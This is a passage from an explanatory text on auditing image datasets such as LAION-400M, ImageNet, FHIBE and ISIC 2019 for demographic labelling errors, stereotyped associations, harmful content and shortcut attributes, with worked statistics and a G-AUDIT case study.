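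The classifiers labelled about 42% of the boxes as men, 35% as women and the rest as mixed or unclear. By race, they labelled about 28% as White, four times the share labelled Black, the next largest category, and more than half as unclear. White people therefore made up at least 56% of the boxes that got a race label. Even if every race label were correct, White people could make up anything from 28% to more than 78% of all the boxes, depending on who is in the unclear ones. Girrbach and colleagues think the true White share is higher than they measured, because on test images the classifier wrongly labelled White people as unclear more often than people of other races. Across the full collection, however, its scores for "Black" and "unclear" tended to rise together, which suggests that it may also have missed many Black people.

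### What a kappa of 0.64 means

Two people then labelled 648 of the images by hand, and Girrbach and colleagues compared their race labels with each other's and with the classifier's. They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of images on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two labellers each call 90% of the people White and 10% something else. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the images. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

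Kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and the humans and 0.654 between the two humans. The researchers chose the images to cover all the predicted groups. If the eight labels were about equally common, chance agreement would be one in eight, and these kappas would mean that the two humans gave the same label about 70% of the time and the classifier matched them about 68% of the time. With 648 images, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

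The classifier is only about as good as a second annotator, and two people labelling the same pictures disagree on three in ten. Better software would not fix this, because there is no correct perceived race for it to learn, only the judgements of particular observers. A count made with this classifier therefore estimates how people like those observers would label the faces. Most of the disagreement is between particular labels, such as White, Latino and Middle Eastern, or East Asian and Southeast Asian, so a combined count of the two Asian groups would be more dependable than a separate count of either.

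### How errors distort a count

Even if there were a correct label for everyone, a labeller that is usually right can get a group's share badly wrong. Suppose a group makes up a true share *s* of N people. The labeller correctly detects a fraction *a* of its members and wrongly adds a fraction *b* of everyone else. It finds aNs real members and bN(1 − s) false ones, so the observed share is

a·s + b(1 − s) = b + (a − b)·s.

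The race classifier was right 87% of the time, so take a = 0.87. If the 13% of mistakes are spread evenly over the seven other labels, each label wrongly receives about 2% of the people who don't belong to it, so b = 0.02. A group that makes up 2% of the people then appears as 0.02 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 3.7%. Among 1,000 people the labeller would find about 17 of the 20 real members and add about 20 others, so more than half of those it counted wouldn't belong to the group. Other shares come out as follows:

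| True share | Observed share |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 6.3% |
| 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 30% | 27.5% |
| 60% | 53.0% |

Labelling errors make small groups look larger than they are and large groups look smaller, so the dataset seems more balanced than it is. The errors cancel only where s = b/(1 − a + b), which is 13.3% here.

An auditor can estimate a group's true share *s* from the share a classifier reports by using *a*, the fraction of group members it labels correctly, and *b*, the fraction of other people it wrongly assigns to the group: s = (observed share − b)/(a − b). For small groups, the estimate depends heavily on *b*. If the observed share is 3.7%, the true share is 3.1% when *b* is 1% but 0.8% when *b* is 3%. Test scores can hide this problem because test sets usually contain equal numbers from each group. On such a set, 92% of the people Girrbach and colleagues' classifier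 labelled Latino had that label in the test data. With the same error rates, the figure would be about 62% in a collection where 2% of people were Latino.

The formula also assumes that the errors don't depend on the rest of the picture, but they often do. Wang and colleagues looked at people in OpenImages whose gender an annotator probably couldn't judge, because the person covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or a program found no face. Annotators had labelled 69% of them male, and the figure in COCO was 77%. The surroundings seem to have influenced the guesses. Among these people, the label "male" was 4.5 times as common as "female" in outdoor transport scenes and 2.9 times as common on sports fields, but only 1.2 times as common in shops and restaurants.

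Some of those guesses were surely right, since there may have been more men than women on the sports fields, and a person's build can be recognisable from behind. But when annotators use the scene to guess gender, an audit of who appears in which scene will partly measure the annotators' expectations. Girrbach and colleagues' gender classifier similarly tends to rely on clothing when most of a person is hidden. In the invented set, if a labeller mislabelled 10% of the women doctors as men and made no other mistakes, the odds ratio between gender and job would rise from 17 to 19.5.

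### Tests that allow for labelling errors

Lafargue and colleagues try to account for labelling errors in their statistics. They audited 10,000 computer-generated faces and 1,500 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. They used an existing network to label gender and age, and trained their own to label Fitzpatrick skin types. Their network labelled skin type correctly for 76% of the generated faces and at most 65% of the CelebA photographs.

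One method for testing whether a group has the expected share starts by measuring the labeller's accuracy A for that group. It then replaces a random fraction 1 − A of the labels with random draws from the reference distribution, runs three standard tests, repeats this many times, and takes the median p-value for each test. The final result is the one that at least two of the three tests agree on. Of 135 such checks, 20 found no significant skew, compared with six when labelling errors were ignored.

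If the labels give a group a share *p* and the reference share is *q*, the average share after the replacement is A·p + (1 − A)·q, where A is the labeller's accuracy. The gap from the reference becomes A(p − q), so at 80% accuracy a ten-point gap shrinks to eight. On average, the correction can only shrink gaps, whatever kind of mistake the labeller makes. But labelling errors often make gaps look too small already, as they do when a group makes up 2% of the images and the reference share is 10%. In those cases the correction moves the estimate further from the truth.

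Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that their other test, which compares men with women, too readily finds no difference. They accept this because they don't want many false alarms to put people off using the method. A finding of no difference is therefore much weaker evidence than a finding of a difference. That may be acceptable for a reluctant company's first screening, but it is a poor compromise for an auditor whose job is to find skews. The differences the test did find look solid. In CelebA, 73% of the women were in their twenties, against 36% of the men.

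### Whether to label people at all

Many researchers object to labelling people by race and gender at all, however accurate the labels. Race has no basis in genetic variation, and its categories differ from one country to another. The categories in the LAION-400M labels don't follow a single principle, since "Black" and "White" refer to skin colour, "East Asian" to geography and "Latino" to ethnicity. Girrbach and colleagues also had to decide by hand where countries belong, for instance when they moved Iran from South Asia to the Middle East. People who fit none of the categories don't appear in the results. A guess about someone's gender can misgender them. Once labels exist for 200 million people, later researchers may treat them as facts, or somebody may use them for surveillance.

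Girrbach and colleagues accept nearly all of this but label people anyway. They argue that race exists in people's minds and has real effects, and that models trained on web pictures demonstrably absorb the stereotypes. Without labels, they say, nobody could trace those stereotypes to the data or notice that a collection has more men than women. They treat the labels as statistics about groups, not as claims about individuals, and release the race and gender labels only to people who ask and accept terms of use.

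The reply is convincing for large groups whose treatment depends on how others see them. If a model's output depends on whether a person looks Black, perceived race is what an auditor needs to measure, even though it's a social construction. The reply is much less convincing for small groups that have no reliable visual signs. Annotators of FACET, another labelled image set, marked fewer than 1% of people as non-binary, and with a share that low, even a tiny rate of false labels would outnumber the real cases. Girrbach and colleagues leave non-binary people out, so their audit can't show whether LAION-400M portrays them well or badly, and they admit that the omission contributes to the erasure of non-binary people from datasets.

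### Asking the people themselves

The alternative is to ask the people in the pictures. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, which Sony's AI division built from pictures people submitted of themselves. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. All of them gave informed consent, and the median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. People can withdraw their pictures at any time without returning the money, and Sony promises to replace the pictures with similar ones where it can.

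Xiang and colleagues asked participants to describe themselves. They asked for pronouns rather than gender identity, because pronouns are usually public and gender identity can be sensitive, and for ancestry rather than race, because racial categories differ between countries. They also recorded skin tone, and found that gaps in model performance were much larger between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one of them. An audit that uses skin tone as a stand-in for race would miss some of those gaps.

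The FHIBE team collected 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, and spent around $450,000 more on checking, legal work and a data platform. That comes to roughly $74 for each published image, not counting pay for the 25 staff who worked on the project at various times over two to three years. At $10.75 an image, a collection the size of LAION-400M would cost $4.3 billion. Sony offers FHIBE only for testing models and reducing their bias, not for training them from scratch.

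Self-reported labels can also be wrong, because people may submit somebody else's pictures to get paid. The team removed 3,848 images that they suspected were submitted by someone other than the person shown. They then searched online by hand for 400 randomly chosen remaining participants and found pictures of 14 (3.5%). The suspicious images more often showed older people and people with lighter skin. Suppliers had offered more money for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which may have encouraged impostors. If so, the self-reported labels are least reliable for the groups that were hardest to recruit.

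FHIBE can help auditors check the programs that label people in web collections, because its participants have stated their pronouns, though it can't show who is in those collections. When Xiang and colleagues asked OpenAI's CLIP to choose among gender-related descriptions, it often misgendered people with unconventional hairstyles, such as long-haired people who use "he". It also gave a gender-neutral description to 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she". If an auditor labelled 100 people from each group this way and dropped the neutral cases, about 31 people who use "he" and 62 who use "she" would remain.

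## Finding stereotyped associations and harmful content

Once the people in a collection have labels, even imperfect ones, an auditor can count what appears with each group in the pictures and captions. The same audit can look for content that is harmful in itself, such as slurs and pictures taken without consent.

### Measuring an association

Take a group *g*, such as women, and a feature *w* of an image, such as the label "nurse" or a word in the caption. If P(g) is the group's share of all the images and P(g | w) its share of the images with that feature, the relative change is

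Δ = P(g | w) / P(g) − 1.

Women appear in 49% of the invented photographs and in 340 of the 400 nurse photographs, or 85%. Dividing 0.85 by 0.49 gives 1.73, so Δ is +73%. Δ is the ratio used earlier for representation skew, minus one, with the whole collection as the reference distribution. The auditor therefore needs no outside figures, but can't detect a skew that is the same throughout the collection. If the collection contained only the 400 nurse photographs, women would appear in 85% of both the nurse photographs and the whole collection, and Δ would be zero.

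Other audits use pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(g, w) = log [ P(g, w) / (P(g) × P(w)) ].

P(g, w) is the share of images that have both the group and the feature, and P(g) × P(w) is the share you would expect if the two were unrelated. For women and nurses the fraction is 0.34 / (0.49 × 0.40), which is 1.73 again, because P(g, w) / P(w) is the same thing as P(g | w). So

PMI(g, w) = log(1 + Δ),

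or 0.55 with natural logarithms. The logarithm treats increases and decreases alike: a doubling is +0.69 and a halving is −0.69, where Δ would give +100% and −50%. In the invented set, PMI is 0.55 for women and nurses, 0.39 for men and doctors, −0.67 for women and doctors, and −1.22 for men and nurses. Adding the first two and subtracting the others gives 2.83, the logarithm of the odds ratio of 17.

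The two measures share a limitation. A group can't make up more than 100% of anything, so Δ can't exceed 1/P(g) − 1. That ceiling is +104% for the women in the invented set and +1,900% for a group with 5% of the images. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) use a measure that allows for this, Ducher's Z. For a positive association it is

Z = [P(g, w) − P(g)P(w)] / [min(P(g), P(w)) − P(g)P(w)].

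The denominator is the largest gap that the two totals allow. For women and nurses, Z is 0.144 / 0.204, or 0.71, so the association is 71% of the strongest possible.

### Crime words and sentiment in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues measured relative change in LAION-400M, using their own labels for perceived gender and race. They collected every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime words, dropped those where the people were unclear or mixed, and compared each group's share with its baseline in the whole collection. Men appeared 57% more often than their baseline, Black people 51% and Middle Eastern people 206%. The increases were smaller for Southeast Asian (20%), Latino (19%) and South Asian people (13%). White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often.

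The figure for Middle Eastern people is the largest partly because the group is small. If they made up 3% of the people with a race label, they would make up about 9% of those in crime-captioned images. Men's share rose from a little over half to around four-fifths, which is most of the way to 100%. If crime captions are rarer than either group, Z would be about 0.6 for men and 0.06 for Middle Eastern people. The relative change is still the better guide to how a group is portrayed, because it is the same in both directions. A picture of a Middle Eastern person is also three times as likely as the average picture to have a crime word in its caption. But if 1% of all captions had such a word, only 3% of the captions for Middle Eastern people would.

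The list of crime words is less precise than the percentages make it seem. It includes "burglar", "thug" and "terrorist", but also "acquittal", "prosecution" and "warrant", which could come from captions about lawyers or judges. Girrbach and colleagues removed words that didn't clearly point to crime, such as "insane", but kept "battery", which also appears in captions about phones and cars. Still, no single word explains the link with men, since of the 59 words common enough to test individually, only "felony" was not associated more with men.

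The race classifier may also have distorted the figure for Middle Eastern people. If it mislabelled White people as Middle Eastern roughly at random, the true association is stronger than 206%. If it relied on uniforms or ruined buildings to identify people as Middle Eastern, it would have put too many war photographs in the group and exaggerated the association.

Girrbach and colleagues also scored the captions with VADER, a program that adds up positive and negative words from a dictionary. Among the captions it did not score as neutral, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% of those for women. The negative share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%. A trained sentiment classifier confirmed the difference between men and women.

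To separate what the pictures show from the words that websites put beside them, Girrbach and colleagues had a language model that accepts images write a new description of each person. Only 0.1% to 0.3% of these descriptions contained crime words, but such words appeared almost three times as often for men as for women, and twice as often for people labelled Middle Eastern as for those labelled White. Average sentiment was about the same for Black and White people. This is weak evidence that the negativity in captions of Black people comes from the text around the pictures, while for Middle Eastern people it comes partly from what the pictures show, often armed conflict. The evidence is weak because developers train such models to be inoffensive, which could hide a real difference.

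### Sorting descriptions into topics

A list of crime words can only find links with crime. To find a wider range of associations, Girrbach and colleagues turned their 200 million generated descriptions into embeddings and trained sparse autoencoders on them. Like the autoencoder in AEquity, a sparse autoencoder learns by reconstructing its input. It has a very large number of building blocks, called features, but can use only a few for each description (20 or 32 here), so each feature tends to represent one recurring theme, such as cricket.

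The researchers then had to name the features. They took 2,392 topic names from two existing lists, one from Google and one from the news industry, and matched each feature with the five topics whose embeddings were closest to it. They also counted how often each feature was active for each of 14 groups, such as South Asian women. For a group *g* and a topic *t*, they combined the two over all features F_j:

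P(g, t) = Σ_j P(g | F_j) × P(t | F_j) × P(F_j).

They calculated the PMI from this, and repeated the calculation with 24 autoencoders and 20 ways of grouping similar topics. They added up the scores over the groupings, so the published numbers can be used to rank topics but can't be converted back into percentages.

Many of the results are unsurprising, such as cricket for South Asian men and Islam for Middle Eastern people. The top topics for Middle Eastern men also include firearms and the military, and those for Black women include poverty and hunger. White women's top topics include beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers, and White men's include ageing, men's health and ice hockey. Girrbach and colleagues take the general topics for White people as a sign that they are the default in the collection. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, since the highest possible score is lowest for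 the largest group, so its top topics will tend to be only mildly distinctive.

The topic names are less reliable than the grouping. "Java (programming language)" ranked first for Southeast Asian men because it stood in for the island of Java. Girrbach and colleagues couldn't explain why "volcanic eruption" appeared for Black women. They summarised curling, hoop (rhythmic gymnastics) and rings (artistic gymnastics), also topics for Black women, as sports, but the descriptions dwell on people's appearance, so these topics seem more likely to reflect curly hair and jewellery. "Assault" ranks fourth for Black men, among many basketball and football topics, and may come from descriptions of tackles. The descriptions behind a topic like that should be read before it is reported as a stereotype.

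Dominguez-Catena and colleagues looked for stereotypes in facial expressions instead. They sampled about a million links from LAION-5B, the larger successor to LAION-400M, and found 79,902 usable faces. Two programs labelled each face by age, gender and race, and a third labelled its expression. Men were linked with anger (Z = 0.42) and women with happiness (Z = 0.19). If 60% of all the faces were men, a Z of 0.42 would mean about 77% of the angry faces were men.

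The narrow confidence intervals around these values account only for sampling error. The expression program was right 66.4% of the time on its own test set, and if it tends to classify men's neutral faces as angry, a larger sample won't correct that error. The pattern appears with both of the programs that labelled gender, but this is not evidence that the expression labels are correct, because both analyses used the same expression program. The gender programs also disagree even on the share of men, which one put at 57% to 61% of the faces and the other at over 70%.

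### Searching for harmful content

In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) audited two older collections. The first was the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Only three of its classes describe people, but face-analysis programs found between 101,070 and 132,201 people in it. Prabhu and Birhane used another program to score how sexually explicit the images in each class were, then searched by hand the classes that stood out: bikinis, two kinds of swimsuit, miniskirts and bras. They confirmed 62 pornographic or voyeuristic pictures, some taken without the woman's knowledge. This is a minimum, because they concentrated on classes that the programs had flagged. Commercial face-search sites easily identified people in such pictures, including teachers and professors.

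The problem with the second collection, Tiny Images, was easier to find because it was in the list of labels. Its creators had taken nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and downloaded pictures for each one, 79 million in total. The nouns included racial slurs, and VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 million tiny images data set* reports nearly 2,000 images under one of them. The creators withdrew the collection, apologised, and asked others to delete their copies. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they said the images are so small, at 32 by 32 pixels, that people can struggle to recognise what they show, so checking by hand would not guarantee that every offensive image was removed. Two widely used smaller sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, had already been drawn from the collection.

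The full version of ImageNet, with about 14 million images, took its labels from the same source. Its team had started to clean it before this audit appeared, and judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people to be potentially offensive. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, the team announced the removal of 600,040 images. It eventually filtered out 2,702 categories, partly because it also rejected labels that a picture can't show. The team says the filtering doesn't affect the 1,000-class version, though it also made a copy of that version with blurred faces.

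Web collections contain too much text for anyone to read, so Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, used a program that detects hate speech. They ran it on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The program estimates the probability that each caption is hateful, targeted or aggressive, and the researchers counted captions that scored above 0.5 on any of the three. The share of captions counted, which they call the Hate Content Rate, was 0.298% in the smaller collection and 0.344% in the larger one. They report a 12% increase, based on the closest ends of the two confidence intervals, while the central estimates differ by 15%.

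These rates are so low that false alarms could account for many of the flagged captions. A program that wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 500 would produce a rate of 0.2% from false alarms alone. One flagged caption, which scored 0.90 for hatefulness, was a political headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Readers would disagree about whether it is hateful or just partisan. The difference between the two collections is more reliable than either rate, because a constant rate of false alarms would raise both by about the same amount. But it doesn't show that size was the cause, because LAION's builders also loosened their CLIP filter for the larger collection, lowering the minimum similarity from 0.30 to 0.28.

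LAION's filter for unsafe images looks only at the picture. Among the images it rated safe, 0.24% had captions that the program rated as probably hateful. Because safe images are the great majority, roughly two-thirds or more of the hateful captions would remain after filtering. Some violent captions about women accompanied harmless pictures. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering text and images together, and publishing the raw scores so that each user can choose a threshold, which might be stricter for a model that illustrates children's stories than for one that makes stock photos. Girrbach and colleagues later used the same program on all of LAION-400M and found higher hate scores for captions of women's pictures than of men's. Many of the highest scores were for sexual content.

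In 2023, researchers found that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the collection and in 2024 released a cleaned version, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues examined.

### When an association is a stereotype

Men do commit most violent crime, but the captions come from websites, so the 57% figure measures what those sites choose to publish as much as it measures crime. Even an accurate link can mislead a user who applies it to one person, since nearly all pictures of men have nothing to do with crime. But an auditor who objected to every true correlation would also have to object to harmless ones, such as the link between old age and retirement. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stories written by language models, asks crowd workers to rate how harmful such links are. Its instructions give the retirement link as an example of a generally benign one,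 and a link between basic education and conservative politics as an example of one that could reinforce a harmful stereotype.

Captions about victims are harder to handle. The caption "Mourners remember Black teenager killed in homicide" on a photograph of a vigil would add to the 51% because it contains a crime word, just as a police photograph of a suspect would. VADER would probably score the caption as negative, and a hate-speech program could misread it too. Girrbach and colleagues note that crime words can appear for harmless reasons, but their count doesn't separate suspects from victims, police officers and lawyers.

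A raw count that ignores the role each person played is reasonable for guessing what a model might learn, because CLIP-style training associates a picture with its caption regardless of role. It isn't enough to support the claim that the collection portrays Black people as criminals. For that, someone would have to read a sample of captions from each group and sort them by role, which would take a few days.

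In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), Meister, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to predict the perceived gender of the people in COCO and OpenImages after removing more and more of each picture. They scored the predictions by area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the program could use | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 0.93 | 0.81 |
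| A list of the labelled objects | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| The scene, with a black box over the person | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| A white box where the person was, and nothing else | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| The average red, green and blue | 0.58 | 0.59 |

In COCO, skateboards and ties were associated with men, and handbags and hair driers with women. Even ten objects chosen at random from the 80 that COCO labels gave a score of 0.58. Meister and colleagues suggest that average colour predicts gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women are close to the camera. They also found that size in the frame differed by gender, with women taking up 18% of the image and men 13%. Wang and colleagues found the reverse in COCO using REVISE, perhaps because the two teams counted different images or people.

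These results suggest that removing every gender cue is not feasible. Meister and colleagues examined a method meant to hide gender by erasing parts of the image, and 77% of the pixels it erased were in the background, where they might be needed to recognise objects. A statistically reliable link with gender also can't be the test for a stereotype, because by that test the colour green in a picture would count as a stereotype of men. Meister and colleagues do not claim that the cues are harmful. They want practitioners to decide which ones are acceptable for a given use, with help from the communities affected.

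A workable rule is to call an association stereotyped when it ties a group to something people would reasonably find demeaning or limiting, and when the model's use would let it affect how someone is treated. Both conditions require judgement, and in practice whoever writes the list makes it. For ImageNet, that was the team that built the collection, which acknowledges that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time. The team also warns that a "safe" label is only an inoffensive one, and that applying it to someone from a photograph may still be wrong. *StereoTales* leaves the decision to crowd workers, though the worked examples in their instructions also steer their answers.

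The people depicted in a collection are better placed than its builders to recognise an insult, but they can only judge the associations an auditor shows them. In LAION-400M, captions beside pictures of men score worse for crime words and sentiment, while captions beside pictures of women score worse for hate speech. An auditor who checked only crime words and sentiment would have missed the hate speech and could not have shown it to women to judge.

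## Testing whether a known attribute could become a shortcut

An association between a group and a label affects a model's predictions only if the model can learn it from the images. Sometimes it can't because nothing in the images reveals the group. An auditor can test for this before anyone trains the final model.

### Utility and detectability

A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a model uses in place of the features the task is about. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of skin photographs from two clinics that used different cameras. One mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general dermatology practice. One of the clinics also regularly put rulers in its pictures to track how lesions grew. A model trained on both sets could learn to associate a ruler or a camera with cancer. It would do well on more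 photographs from the same clinics and worse on a picture from somebody's phone. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, which covers 13 clinical datasets, found that the usual way of testing overestimated accuracy by 20% on average because of hidden cues like these.

An attribute can become a shortcut only if it helps to predict the label and a network can infer it from the image. Drenkow and colleagues call these two properties utility and detectability. Suppose the hospital's records show that 80% of the nurses in the invented photographs work nights, and 20% of the doctors do. Night work then predicts a person's job about as well as gender does. But most photographs show cues to gender and none show working hours, so only gender can become a shortcut. Glasses are easy to see, but they don't help to tell doctors from nurses if they are equally common in both jobs.

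The usual measure of utility is mutual information. For an attribute *A* and a label *Y*,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The invented set has 60% doctors and 40% nurses, so its entropy is 0.97 bits. Among the men, 88% are doctors, and the entropy is only 0.52. Among the women, 31% are doctors, and it is 0.89. Weighting these by the numbers of men and women gives

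H(Y | A) = 0.51 × 0.52 + 0.49 × 0.89 = 0.70 bits.

The utility of gender is therefore 0.97 − 0.70 = 0.27 bits, which means that knowing someone's gender removes 28% of the uncertainty about their job. Averaging the four PMI values for gender and job, weighted by the number of photographs behind each, gives the same figure once converted to bits. The utility of night work is also 0.27 bits.

### How G-AUDIT measures them

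Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues first used these two scores to screen medical images in *Data AUDIT* (2023). Largely the same team, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, then extended the method to text and tables as G-AUDIT. They posted a preprint in 2025 and published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026.

Utility depends only on the labels and the recorded attributes, so G-AUDIT calculates it without training a model. G-AUDIT rescales the mutual information so that 1 means the attribute always matches the label. It also corrects for chance, because an attribute with many values will seem to predict the label by luck. On this scale, gender in the invented set still scores about 0.27, since gender and job each have an entropy close to 1 bit.

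Detectability takes more work to measure because the auditor has to train a network, called a surrogate, to predict the attribute from the image alone. Drenkow and colleagues used ResNet18, a fairly small image network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it for ten more rounds on the medical images. They sorted numerical attributes into bins, such as 18 five-year bands for age.

To predict the attribute for every image without using a network trained on that image, the auditor divides the dataset into parts, typically three in Data AUDIT. The surrogate trains on two parts and predicts the attribute in the third, and the auditor repeats this until every part has predictions. Detectability is the mutual information between the predictions and the true values, again rescaled.

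This procedure can go wrong when the attribute is associated with the label. The photographs don't show anyone's working hours, but a surrogate trained to predict night work can learn to recognise nurses by their uniforms, then predict "nights" for every nurse and "days" for every doctor. It would be right 80% of the time, compared with 56% for always predicting "days". The auditor would wrongly conclude that the photographs reveal working hours, when the surrogate had only learned the original task of telling nurses from doctors.

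G-AUDIT avoids this by splitting the images by label and training a separate surrogate on each part. Among nurses alone, a network can't predict who works nights from the fact that someone is a nurse. Pavlak and colleagues tested the principle with an invented attribute on HAM10000, a skin-lesion dataset. They left the images unchanged and gave each one a random value, varying how strongly the values agreed with the malignant label. When the agreement was strong enough, networks predicted the invented attribute well above chance. When the researchers measured mutual information with the diagnosis held fixed, every confidence interval included zero.

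Splitting by label is right when the condition affects the picture, as a disease affects how a skin lesion looks. It can create a false alarm when the label depends on the data. Drenkow and colleagues use the example of trauma and disease. If each independently affects 10% of patients, and patients die if they have either, then everyone who died without trauma had the disease, but only 10% of those who died with trauma did. An auditor who looked at the deaths separately would find a strong link between two unrelated things, and might report that a network can predict trauma from data about the disease. Statisticians call a label with two causes like this a collider.

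In the doctor and nurse set, whether to split by label depends on where the labels came from. If they came from staff records, the person's job influenced the uniform and so the picture, and the auditor should split by label. If an annotator chose "doctor" or "nurse" by looking at each picture, the label came from the picture and the auditor shouldn't split by it. Drenkow and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity with a collection of medical notes and calculated detectability both ways. The differences were fairly small, so running both versions is a reasonable precaution when the auditor isn't sure which case applies.

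A network can also read an attribute quite well when the attribute's detectability score is only 0.1 or 0.2. Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to some images and tested whether networks could tell which ones. With faint noise, the networks ranked a noisy image above a clean one 71% of the time, but detectability was only 0.05.

### Turning utility into a loss of accuracy

Utility scores are hard to interpret on their own, and Drenkow and colleagues warn that they aren't easily comparable between datasets. G-AUDIT has an optional procedure that translates them into a drop in AUC, the area under the ROC curve:

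1. The auditor invents an attribute that any network can detect, such as a visible watermark in a fixed position, and adds it to every malignant image and no benign one. Its utility is 1.
2. The auditor reverses this for a random selection of images, which lowers the utility to any chosen level.
3. The auditor trains a model to recognise malignant lesions at each level.
4. Each model takes two tests. In one, the watermark follows the same pattern as in training. In the other, it appears on every benign image and no malignant one.
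5. The difference in AUC between the two tests is the estimated worst-case drop for an attribute with that utility.

At a utility of about 0.05, the drop was about 0.2 (for example, from 0.9 to 0.7), which is large for such a weak association. If malignant and benign images were equally common, a watermark with that utility would match the label on about 63% of the images, compared with 50% for a watermark placed at random. Networks probably rely on a fixed mark even when it is often wrong because it is much easier to learn than the look of a melanoma.

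Drenkow and colleagues call this an approximate upper bound. In one way it is very pessimistic, because a clinic using the model would rarely have a cue that points to the wrong diagnosis every time. More often the cue would be missing or the same in every picture, so the model would lose the cue's help without being misled. But the procedure tests one attribute at a time, and a model that combined several weak shortcuts could lose more performance than the estimate for any one of them.

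Pavlak and colleagues have better evidence that the two scores predict effects on trained models. They added several kinds of artefact to skin images with varying strengths of association. A statistical test on detectability correctly identified 32 of 36 combinations as visible. The four it missed were all mild JPEG compression, which had almost no effect on the trained models. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger drops in AUC, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order) between 0.72 and 0.80.

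### The ISIC 2019 audit

ISIC 2019 is a public collection for training programs to recognise skin cancer, with 25,331 training images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. Drenkow and colleagues reduced its diagnoses to malignant and benign and excluded images with missing attributes, so some scores may come from fewer images. These are the preprint's results:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
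|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

*New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, an August 2026 Jerusalem Post article about G-AUDIT, lists the same top three. The estimated worst-case drop in AUC for them is about 0.2.

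Image height has no obvious link to cancer, and the researchers had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels before giving it to the surrogates. They suggest that original size stands in for the type of camera or the clinic. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, ISIC 2019 combines images of varying resolution from several earlier collections, including HAM10000, BCN 20000 and MSK. The top three rows are therefore probably one finding, that a network can roughly identify an image's source and that some sources have a larger share of malignant lesions than others. In the earlier audit of HAM10000, which has images from two sites, Pavlak and colleagues also ranked data source as the greatest concern.

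Age has about two-thirds of the utility of year but much lower detectability. It is also a real risk factor for skin cancer, so it might be sensible for a model to use it. Sex resembles the faint noise. Its detectability is only 0.168, but the surrogate's F1 score for it (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.736.

### What a utility of zero leaves open

A utility of 0.000 for skin colour means that the share of malignant lesions barely differed between skin types in the audited images. It doesn't show that ISIC 2019 serves people with dark skin well. If a collection had 9,900 images of light skin and 100 of dark skin, and 40% of the lesions in each group were malignant, skin colour would have a utility of exactly zero, but a model would have only 40 malignant lesions on dark skin to learn from.

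Mutual information also gives little weight to small groups. If 1% of the images show dark skin, and 10% of the lesions on dark skin are malignant compared with 40% of the others, the utility of skin colour is only about 0.003 bits. A model trained on that collection could still learn to treat lesions on dark skin as a quarter as likely to be malignant. Random errors in the skin-type labels would lower the score further by weakening any real association between skin type and malignancy.

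Opposite associations can also cancel out. If one clinic had more malignant lesions among its darker-skinned patients and another had fewer, the pooled utility would be close to zero. A network that could recognise the clinic could still learn both patterns. There is no evidence that this happened in ISIC 2019, but the same team ranked skin type as the second greatest concern in HAM10000, one of the collections in that dataset. An auditor who finds near-zero utility in a pooled dataset should repeat the calculation for each source.

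The score also doesn't show whether the diagnoses are equally reliable for all skin types, or whether a disease looks different on darker skin. To learn how well the collection serves dark-skinned patients, a builder needs counts by skin type and diagnosis, and then a trained model's accuracy for each group.

### Training models without part of a hospital's data

G-AUDIT estimates whether a model could learn a shortcut. In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) train models on altered versions of a dataset to test how readily the models learn shortcuts. They used slides of two kinds of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). TCGA slides come from many medical centres, which may differ in how they stain and scan tissue.

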